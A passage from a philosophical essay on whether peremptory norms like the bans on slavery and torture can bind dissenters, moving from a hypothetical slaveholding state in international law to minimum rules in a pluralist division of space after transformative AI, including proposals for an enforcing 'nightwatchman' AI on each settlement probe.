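The Austrian lawyer Alfred Verdross tried to give the idea a firmer legal basis in *Forbidden Treaties in International Law* (1937). National courts refuse to enforce immoral contracts, and he took this to be a general principle of law that also binds states. He therefore argued that a treaty is void if it prevents a state from performing its basic moral tasks, such as keeping order, defending itself or caring for its people. A treaty obliging a government to close its hospitals, for example, would be void.

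Verdross's theory would void a treaty in which Corvane promised to supply a neighbour with slaves, but it does not directly cover a country that keeps slaves without any treaty. A test of morality can also become political. A reader in 1937 could easily have applied Verdross's point about self-defence to the treaties that had disarmed Germany and Austria after the First World War.

Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009), in *YJIL Symposium*, summarise a theory that applies to Corvane more directly, in which the state is a fiduciary. A fiduciary holds power over another person's interests and must use it on that person's behalf, as a trustee or parent does. Criddle and Fox-Decent take from Kant the argument that parents owe their children care because they brought them into the world without asking them. A state likewise has power over people who cannot exercise that power themselves, so it must treat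 each of them as a person able to hold rights, and it breaks this duty if it supports slavery.

Corvane objects to the ban as a sovereign, but on the fiduciary theory it cannot have a sovereign's powers without the duties that come with them. It could answer that its slaves are property, and that owners have no fiduciary duties to their property. But its laws order slaves to work and punish them for running away, which makes sense only if slaves are people who can understand and obey an order.

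Readers on the same page object to Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory. Patrick O'Donnell doubts that followers of Locke will accept the comparison between parents and states. John Dehn thinks the theory explains limits on how a state governs its own people but stretches too far when it covers outsiders. *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2009) extends the duty to non-citizens under a state's power, which would include captives that Corvane brings in from abroad. Dehn's objection is stronger for aggression, because the victims are usually outside the attacker's power until the war begins.

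The theory also produces a different list of peremptory norms from the one in the International Law Commission's annex. Criddle and Fox-Decent would add a ban on public corruption, because officials must use a country's wealth for its people. Like the annex, they leave out the ban on piracy, in their case because it restrains private people rather than states. The Commission's test depends on what states have accepted, so a theory of what states ought to accept cannot show which norms meet it, even if both results seem sensible.

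### Who decides what is fundamental

Prosper Weil objected to ranking norms in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983). He thought international law exists partly to let states with different beliefs live together, which it can do only if it stays fairly neutral between them. He argued that if some norms rank above others because they express the values of the international community, some states will claim to speak for that community and impose their values on the rest.

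Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 supports Weil's worry. Before invading, Italy cited slavery in Ethiopia as one reason the country did not deserve the protection of the League of Nations. Slavery did exist there, and condemning it was right, but that did not entitle Italy to conquer the country. A state that breaks a norm binding on it can still have a good objection to the state that offers to enforce it.

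A majority can also be wrong about the norm itself. Suppose 180 slaveholding states accepted, as a peremptory norm, that every country must return escaped slaves, and one country refused. If the Commission's test depended only on how many states accepted a norm and which regions they came from, the norm would legally bind that country. The country would still be morally right to refuse, so its refusal would not be void on Estlund's theory. Waldron's duty would not apply either, because the institution is unjust. But Hobbes would leave the country in the same position as Corvane. Anyone who thinks the two countries' positions differ must therefore consider what a norm requires, as well as how many states support it.

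In October 2022, the Holy See's observer, Gabriele Caccia, found a similar tension in the Commission's text. He said that peremptory norms presuppose an order founded on shared moral values and "not on raw power", and asked how this could fit with a majority rule. Tladi would not drop the rule. According to the United Nations, he replied to Armenia's appeal to moral law by saying that every state would have rejected a text based on natural law. He also said that only five states had asked for a higher threshold of acceptance.

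Tladi answered the worry about power more broadly with an old adage that jus cogens is "a weapon of the weak and the disenfranchised" against abuses by the powerful and the privileged. The Gambia's case against Myanmar is a good example, since a small country could bring it without military force. Orakhelashvili, also unimpressed by the critics, wrote in Opinio Juris' *YJIL Symposium* (2009) that decades of scholarly opposition had had little influence on how the concept developed. That lack of influence does not show that the critics were wrong.

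Weil and Tladi are partly talking about different parties. Corvane is weak compared with the other 192 states, and a voluntarist will want to protect it from them. But its government is very strong compared with the slaves, who have no embassy and no vote at the United Nations. Tladi's adage is most convincing when applied to the slaves. It is less convincing as a general description of how states use peremptory norms, since a powerful state can cite them against a weak one, as Italy did with slavery before the modern category existed. The sensible response is to be much stricter about who may enforce a norm than about whether it binds.

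### The people who did not agree to be slaves

Corvane's case against the ban depends on an appealing principle, that nobody should have power over a party that has not agreed to it. Yet Corvane has far more power over its 200,000 slaves than any court would have over Corvane, and none of them agreed to it. If the principle applies to people, Corvane is violating it. If it applies only to states, the government has to explain why only a state's refusal counts. It can hardly answer that a state speaks for its people, because a fifth of them had no say in the objection.

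This inconsistency does not prove that Corvane has a duty. The government could drop the principle and say that masters are simply superior. But then it could no longer complain that others were binding it without its consent.

A better argument begins with the people to whom Corvane owes the duty. A mugger must leave other people's wallets alone even if he never agreed to, and he cannot release himself by announcing that he rejects the rule. Only a wallet's owner can give him permission to take it. Corvane likewise owes the duty not to enslave people to those people themselves, but it addressed its objections to other governments. Even if all those governments had accepted the objections, they could not have waived the slaves' claims.

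The slaves' lack of consent therefore removes the reason to treat Corvane's refusal as settling whether it is bound. It does not give a court authority over every detail of emancipation. Estlund's or Waldron's argument is more useful for justifying that authority.

Lack of consent is also not the whole reason slavery is wrong. If some of Corvane's slaves said they accepted their position, that would prove little, because their masters can punish them for any other answer. Philosophers disagree about whether a free choice to become a slave is valid. On what Estlund calls a hardline consent theory, it is valid if it expresses the person's real will. Nozick accepted this result. Kant and many consent theorists reject it because they think some rights cannot be given away. A hardliner could accept slavery in a country where every slave had truly volunteered, but Corvane's slaves have not all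 done so.

Other countries have a much stronger case for enforcement if the slaves ask for help, as Vattel thought. But outsiders should not assume that the slaves would accept every kind of rescue. They might welcome a blockade of the salt trade but reject an invasion likely to kill thousands of them. The case for outside help also does not entitle the rescuers to govern Corvane afterwards.

This argument also covers genocide, torture and apartheid, since their victims did not agree to them either. But it doesn't explain why the prohibitions on these acts are peremptory when other norms are not. A factory that poisons a river also harms people who never agreed, yet most rules on pollution are ordinary law. The argument is much less useful in a dispute like the one over seabed mining, where people disagree about whether anyone is wronged.

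Corvane can still deny that its slaves have claims of their own. These grounds may not persuade a community that sincerely believes they have none, and a claimant has to be willing to say that the community is mistaken. That takes sides, and a voluntarist may object to it, but letting Corvane's refusal settle the matter would also take sides, because it would give legal effect only to the masters' view.

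## Whether a settlement after transformative AI could bind communities that never agreed to its minimum rules

Some writers expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, to let people spread to other stars. They also expect people to remain as divided as ever about what is worth doing there. One response is a pluralist settlement, which would give each value community (a group with a shared moral outlook) part of the future and bind every community to a few minimum rules, the floor, whether or not it agreed. A community that rejected the floor would be in much the same position as a state that rejects a peremptory norm.

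### Why people might divide the future

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss such a division in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They doubt that most people will come to share the right moral view and act on it, even with AI advisers far wiser than any human.

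People today agree that health and wealth are good largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. When everyone has plenty of them, someone who values intense pleasure and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied may want very different worlds. More reflection could drive them further apart, because small differences in their starting views can grow as each follows their own reasoning further.

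MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put more hope in trade. In their example, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Some groups could share the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might together create beings who are very blissful and very wise.

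The essay presents trade as the most likely route to a very good future but does not predict that the world will take it. MacAskill estimates the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. *Stratified Utopia* describes a cosmos divided among value systems and gives something like that outcome a probability of about 5 per cent. One reader thought its arguments for a division vague and expected that a war over the future would end with one winner imposing its values on everyone.

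### What these writers say about refusal

The idea of moral trade comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), which defines it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, and either can end it at any time. Ord compares every possible deal with the default, which is what would happen if the parties did not trade. A party who thinks a deal is worse than the default will refuse it.

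Ord discusses enforcement only against people who have made a deal. Since the law would not force Paul to keep to a diet even if he had promised to, Ord suggests that each side could put down a deposit and lose it by breaking the agreement. Other people appear only as observers who may think that a trade has made the world better or worse. Ord does not say whether a deal could ever bind them. His kind of enforcement would also suit minimum rules badly, because a community willing to lose its deposit could go on torturing people.

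*Convergence and Compromise* proposes no rule for communities that refuse to agree, but it gives reasons for and against having one. Someone who doesn't care about animals might threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value, so a common rule against them would be useful. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. They also warn that under majority rule, a majority could ban things it hardly cares about but a minority values greatly.

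A newer proposal, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), would require every spacecraft sent to settle another star to carry an AI too powerful for anyone there to challenge. This "nightwatchman" would stop the colonists from seizing other people's property, endangering the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, but would otherwise let them govern themselves. Enforcement has to be local because news of a crime in a distant galaxy might take millions of years to arrive. Colonists could not leave to govern themselves entirely, even if they rejected the rules.

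The main reason it gives is that one rogue star system could harm all the others. That reason works well for rules about property and experiments that might destroy the universe, but less well for rules about suffering. A colony's torture victims usually live inside it, so its neighbours are harmed only in the sense that they think the world is worse. The case for protecting the victims has to rest on what happens to them. The code would also leave many of them unprotected, because a prison that tortured a few hundred people would cause terrible suffering, but nowhere near an astronomical amount.

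AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. People later receive shares of space under rules against slavery and torture. In an online discussion of the scenario, one reader objected that large parts of the universe would go to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another replied that the rules limited what such people could do, that the settlement might add a right to leave, and that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than wars of religion. Neither explained why the rules would bind a settler who rejected them.

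None of these writers compares the minimum rules with peremptory norms, so the comparison is an inference from their proposals. It has some precedent in political philosophy, where people discussed how groups with different values can live under common rules long before these proposals.

### Rawls, Nozick and Kukathas

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls applied his thought experiment about a fair choice to relations between societies. Liberal peoples choose principles for dealing with one another without knowing how large or strong they are. Rawls argued that "decent" peoples would accept the same principles. These peoples are not liberal democracies, but they respect basic human rights, consult their members and don't attack their neighbours.

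Rawls called a state that refuses to follow these principles an outlaw state. Outlaw states have no part in choosing the principles, but he held that human rights still bind them. Other peoples may condemn and sanction such a state and, in grave cases, intervene by force. In a footnote he imagined a society like the Aztecs' that left its neighbours alone but enslaved its lowest class and sacrificed some of them to its gods. He would first try to persuade its rulers that nobody could cooperate with them while this continued. If the abuses were extreme and sanctions failed, he thought intervention would be acceptable.

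This is the closest of the three older models to the rule that persistent objectors are still bound by peremptory norms. Refusing the rules brings no exemption, and the list of rights that bind everyone is short. Its weakness is that liberal and decent peoples decide who counts as decent. A community that fails their test has no say in it and will suspect, as Prosper Weil did of international law, that some members are presenting their own values as universal.

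Robert Nozick's "framework for utopia", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gave dissenting communities more freedom. It lets people found whatever communities they like, including a commune without private property or a strict religious town, as long as members may leave. A central authority settles disputes between communities and protects the right to leave. Nozick admitted that children were a difficulty, because a child who has never heard of another way of life can hardly choose one. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revisits this framework in light of what transformative AI could make possible and the dangers it would bring.

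Earlier in the same book, Nozick imagined a territory without a government, where most residents hire one protective agency but a few "independents" refuse. He argued that the agency may stop the independents from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. It does not need their consent, because it is protecting its clients from a risk, but it must compensate the independents for the disadvantage, for example by protecting them too.

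The compensation requirement suggests a distinction that the legal exception does not make. A settlement might owe compensation to a harmless community if it stopped the community from doing something merely risky or put it under surveillance as a precaution. It would owe nothing for stopping a community from torturing unwilling people, since on Nozick's theory nobody has a right to do that.

Chandran Kukathas is more suspicious of central authority than either. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He argues that outsiders should not correct a community, however illiberal it is. He fears that any power strong enough to make every community behave well could also spread its own mistakes to all of them. He considers the freedom to leave the most important freedom.

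Susan Moller Okin and other critics replied that the freedom to leave is of little use to, say, a girl whose community has kept her without schooling, money or any knowledge of life elsewhere. Kukathas accepts that people may lose a great deal by leaving, but says that they can still be free to leave.

Advanced technology would make the critics' case stronger. Someone who wants to leave a distant star system needs a ship and a destination, and a community might create members who never want to leave. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions that people could design digital minds never to complain, and participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* worried about believers who instruct their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever.

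Kukathas's model also needs at least one rule that no island can reject. A prisoner being tortured can't use his right to leave unless somebody can make the island release him. In a 1992 article, Kukathas said that communities would have to respect bans on slavery and physical coercion. He therefore disagrees with Rawls more about how demanding the minimum rules should be and who should enforce them than about whether there should be any.

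### Twenty communities and a ban on torture

Suppose that 20 value communities are about to divide the reachable stars into equal shares. Eighteen accept a ban on torture that no community may set aside. The other two, Ostrel and Vey, refuse. Ostrel's members think serious criminals deserve prolonged pain, and they intend to go on inflicting it. Vey tortures nobody, but it rejects all common rules because its members believe each community should be sovereign.

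If the settlement copied international law, either community could exempt itself from an ordinary rule by objecting early and persistently, for example to a common limit on the speed of spacecraft. Neither could exempt itself from the torture ban once the ban had enough support to count as peremptory. The 18 communities supporting the ban are 90 per cent of the 20, close to the 93 per cent in the earlier example about statelessness, but they would also need to be varied. If 15 of them were branches of one church, their agreement would count for much less.

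If five more communities had objected before the ban became peremptory, only 13 of the 20 (65 per cent) would have accepted it, almost certainly too few to make it one of the minimum rules. Seven objections might even prevent the ban from becoming an ordinary general rule. In that case, the 13 could still agree among themselves to ban torture.

The settlement could use other rules. It could require unanimity, or it could let any community opt out of anything.

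| Rule | If 18 of 20 accept the ban | If only 13 of 20 ever accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No common ban. One refusal is enough to block it. | No common ban. |
| Opt-out from everything | The ban binds the 18 for as long as they wish. | The ban binds the 13 for as long as they wish. |
| A floor, with opt-out above it | The ban binds all 20. Ostrel and Vey may object to other rules. | The ban does not enter the floor. The 13 may adopt it among themselves. |

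Requiring unanimity means that nobody can complain of being bound by a rule they rejected, but it also gives Ostrel a veto. If the 18 refuse to share the stars without a ban, Ostrel can block the whole settlement and may demand large concessions to let it go ahead. Ord noticed a related problem in moral trade: someone who thinks that animals don't matter might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. If Ostrel succeeded, a community that had never tortured anyone could also oppose the ban to win concessions.

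If communities can opt out of any rule, none of them has a veto, and the 18 can proceed without Ostrel. But Ostrel's prisoners are no better off than they would be under unanimity, and the 18 can drop the ban whenever it becomes inconvenient. A community could also opt out of the right to leave, which Nozick and Kukathas both rely on.

Only the third rule protects the prisoners, and only if 18 communities accept the ban on torture. It is also dangerous, because those 18 could add other bans to the minimum rules. They might find a life of undifferentiated bliss repellent and forbid it everywhere. Such a ban could pass the same test of numbers and variety as the ban on torture, and it is the kind of majority rule that MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about.

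In international law, the seriousness of a wrong can't replace acceptance by states. A settlement would do better to require both. A rule would become one of the minimum rules only if a very large and varied majority accepted it and it protected people from something done to them against their will. The second condition would exclude a ban on voluntary bliss but not the ban on torture.

Ostrel could object that prisons also hold people against their will, and that most of the 18 have them. It would be right that lack of consent alone does not distinguish torture from imprisonment. The 18 also have to argue that torture is wrong in a way that fair imprisonment is not, because of what it does to the person, and that committing a crime does not make it acceptable to torture someone. Ostrel denies this, and the settlement has to take a side, as it would with Corvane.

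Ostrel's duty to its prisoners, like Corvane's to its slaves, does not depend on how many other communities accept the ban. A large majority matters more when communities claim the authority to define torture for everyone, inspect prisons and use force. If 13 communities claim that authority over seven, their claim is weaker than a large majority's would be, and the attempt is much more likely to end in war.

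### No earlier law to appeal to

When 180 states bind Maravia to a peremptory norm, they can cite the Vienna Convention, which existed before the dispute. The 18 communities may have no comparable earlier agreement. If Vey asks who gave a majority the power to bind it, they can't cite the settlement, because Vey is refusing to join it.

This rules out the argument from consent to the category, the only one a consistent voluntarist could accept. The arguments from derogation and the burden of proof are also of little use, because both depend on rules that states already share.

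The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because some existing law might survive transformative AI. The ban on torture is already peremptory, and a state that founded a colony would keep its existing duties there. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are also responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space. If Ostrel had begun as a colony of an existing state, the ban would have applied to it from the start, and a later declaration of independence would not have released it.

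But value communities need not follow national borders. One might draw members from ninety countries, or consist of digital minds that no state ever counted as people. After ten thousand years, a treaty that some settlers' ancestors had signed would be an odd basis for the case against torture.

Because there is no earlier law, the settlement has to rely on moral arguments for its authority. These arguments are strong enough to justify the ban, as they were for the ban on slavery in Corvane, but they are much weaker for the rest of the settlement. What Ostrel did to its victims does not explain why Vey should accept the 18's map of the galaxies, their taxes or their voting rules. The natural duty to support just institutions might give Vey some reason to accept them, but only if these institutions are fair and Vey could not reasonably live under different ones.

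### Communities that come later

In a settlement meant to last for millions of years, almost every community would be like a newly independent state, bound by rules it had no chance to oppose while they were forming. If 20 communities adopt the minimum rules at the beginning and 20,000 more arise later, 99.9 per cent of all communities will have had no say in those rules.

How much the lack of consent matters depends on the rule. Suppose a new community splits off from one of the original 18 and wants to torture people. It can fairly object that it was never asked about the ban, but its intended victims haven't agreed to be tortured, and its late arrival does not weaken their claims. A new community has a much stronger complaint if every star is already owned when it forms.

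*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* makes a complaint of this second kind, though on behalf of today's poor as well as later generations. By its account of the scenario, people can sell their claims to space, so those who are rich when advanced AI arrives can end up with permanent rights over vast numbers of galaxies. It argues that because resources may determine how long a being can live, someone with one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand.

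It suggests that the settlement could make shares impossible to sell, or allocate only the first 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell to a later process. A similar option discussed in the scenario would release 10 per cent of resources now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. Allocation in stages gives later communities a real say and allows people to correct mistakes between rounds. This seems a good reason to keep the division of resources out of the minimum rules.

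Readers of the same essay pointed out that people could clone themselves to claim more in the next round. A settlement that counts communities would have a similar problem. If Ostrel divides itself into ten communities that think alike, the total rises to 29, and the share supporting the ban falls from 90 to 62 per cent, though the same 18 communities still support it. A state can't multiply its vote so easily, because other states have to recognise the new ones. The settlement would need some equivalent of recognition, and whoever controlled it would have great influence over the minimum rules.

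The founders could at least avoid rushing. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale settlement of space to keep options open, and the nightwatchman proposal would hold back the first spacecraft until people had reflected on the code. A delay of a century would let many more groups form, object and try to persuade the others, but it can't help communities that do not exist until long after the spacecraft leave.

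### Terms that the strong can set

Powerful states have more influence on custom than weak ones, but the test for peremptory norms does not give them more votes. A settlement might openly give them more. In *AI 2040*, an AI training method is forbidden if a majority of nations, weighted by "bargaining clout", generally agree that it is unsafe. One critic, who asks whether *AI 2040* describes a deal at all, objects that this merely gives the strong a well-informed way to use force. The critic argues that real agreements and constitutions are supposed to limit what the parties can bargain over.

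Weighting votes by resources could defeat the ban on torture. Suppose Ostrel controls 25 per cent of all resources, Vey controls 10 per cent, and the other 18 communities hold the remaining 65 per cent between them. Even if all 18 support the ban, it fails, because their votes carry only as much weight as the votes of 13 communities did when all shares were equal.

Power affects bargaining even when votes are unweighted, because each party compares the settlement with what it could get alone. Ord's way of comparing options shows how this works. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a party prefers that outcome.

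| Outcome | The 18 communities | Ostrel |
|---|---|---|
| No settlement | 3 | 4 |
| Settlement with a ban on torture | 9 | 6 |
| Settlement without a ban | 5 | 7 |

Ostrel would prefer a settlement without the ban, but it will agree to the ban if the 18 insist, because it scores 6 with the ban and only 4 without a settlement. Now suppose Ostrel builds a fleet that could seize many stars by itself, which raises its score without a settlement to 6.5. It will now reject the ban unless the 18 add something, such as an extra group of galaxies. The fleet lets Ostrel either continue to torture prisoners or be compensated for stopping, even though its view of punishment is no more reasonable than before. The prisoners don't appear in the table because they aren't a party to the bargain.

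MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the result of any bargain depends heavily on who has power and on what happens if the parties fail to agree. They add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose much of what they have to people who make them. According to the critic of its epilogue, *AI 2040* warns that if people expect power to settle how the future is divided, they will spend the crucial years trying to gain more of it instead of cooperating to reduce risks.

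Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. A settlement could adopt the same rule for its own founding, but there may be nobody at that point able to apply it to the strongest parties.

Minimum rules imposed by the strong are not always bad. If the 18 are powerful and Ostrel is weak, that imbalance will help Ostrel's prisoners. But the 18 can't then cite Ostrel's signature as the reason the ban binds it, since Ostrel signed because it had no better choice. They need the same moral argument they would have needed if Ostrel had refused to sign.

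### Rules that may be very hard to change

Like the law on peremptory norms, the nightwatchman proposal would let legitimate authorities update the code, for example after a vote to add a new prohibition. But Forethought admits that the proposal would lock in a set of rules for a very long time. If the code is too hard to update, it could block moral progress, and if it is too easy to update, someone may change it for bad purposes. A fault shared by every nightwatchman could also be disastrous, because each would have overwhelming power over its star system.

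Distance makes revision harder. The Andromeda galaxy is more than two million light-years away, so a vote that included its inhabitants would take over two million years to collect and as long again to put into effect. Galaxies that drift far enough apart will permanently lose contact. The proposal suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off at that point, since no colony could then endanger the others, but it acknowledges that this would not prevent suffering inside a colony.

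Near-perfect enforcement also prevents states from changing international law by breaking it. States have always been able to change a custom by openly departing from it, as they did with state immunity. A state can also refuse to obey an unjust norm and accept the consequences. In the earlier example of 180 slaveholding states that require everyone to return escaped slaves, one decent country could still hide the people who reached it, but not if a nightwatchman enforced the rule.

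Suppose the ban on torture did enter the floor with 18 supporters, and a century later five of them change their minds, leaving 13. If the ban lapsed whenever its support fell below the original 18, a single community could have ended it by changing sides. Under Tladi's standard for demotion, the ban would survive because only seven of the 20 communities oppose it. It would still bind those seven, even though 13 supporters would not have been enough to create it.

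That is a good result if the five have come to enjoy cruelty, but less clearly good if they have noticed a real mistake in the ban. It might turn out to forbid painful initiation rites that adults freely choose, or to overlook digital minds that suffer in ways its drafters never imagined. *AI 2040* accepts that the exact limits of torture and slavery may take advanced AI considerable thought to work out, and lists what counts as a negative experience among the problems.

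The communities could make the definition easier to change than the ban itself, but a low threshold would let them define torture so narrowly that the ban prohibited little, as American government lawyers did in 2002. Requiring more support to narrow the definition than to extend it to new kinds of victims would be safer. That imbalance would give Ostrel and Vey a fair reason to want an independent court to review each extension.

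As a different safeguard, MacAskill recommends in Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that new institutions expire unless their members reauthorise them. His model is Intelsat, an American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and their temporary status helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later.

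It makes sense to put an expiry date on the nightwatchmen, the voting rules and the inspectors' powers, but not on the ban on torture itself. Vey, which has never tortured anyone, objects mainly to these means of enforcement, and it might accept supervision for fifty years that it would never accept forever. If the ban also had to be renewed, and renewal needed 18 votes, Ostrel could end it with only two allies. If the communities failed to renew the inspectors' powers, Ostrel would still owe it to its prisoners not to torture them, but no common authority could make it stop.
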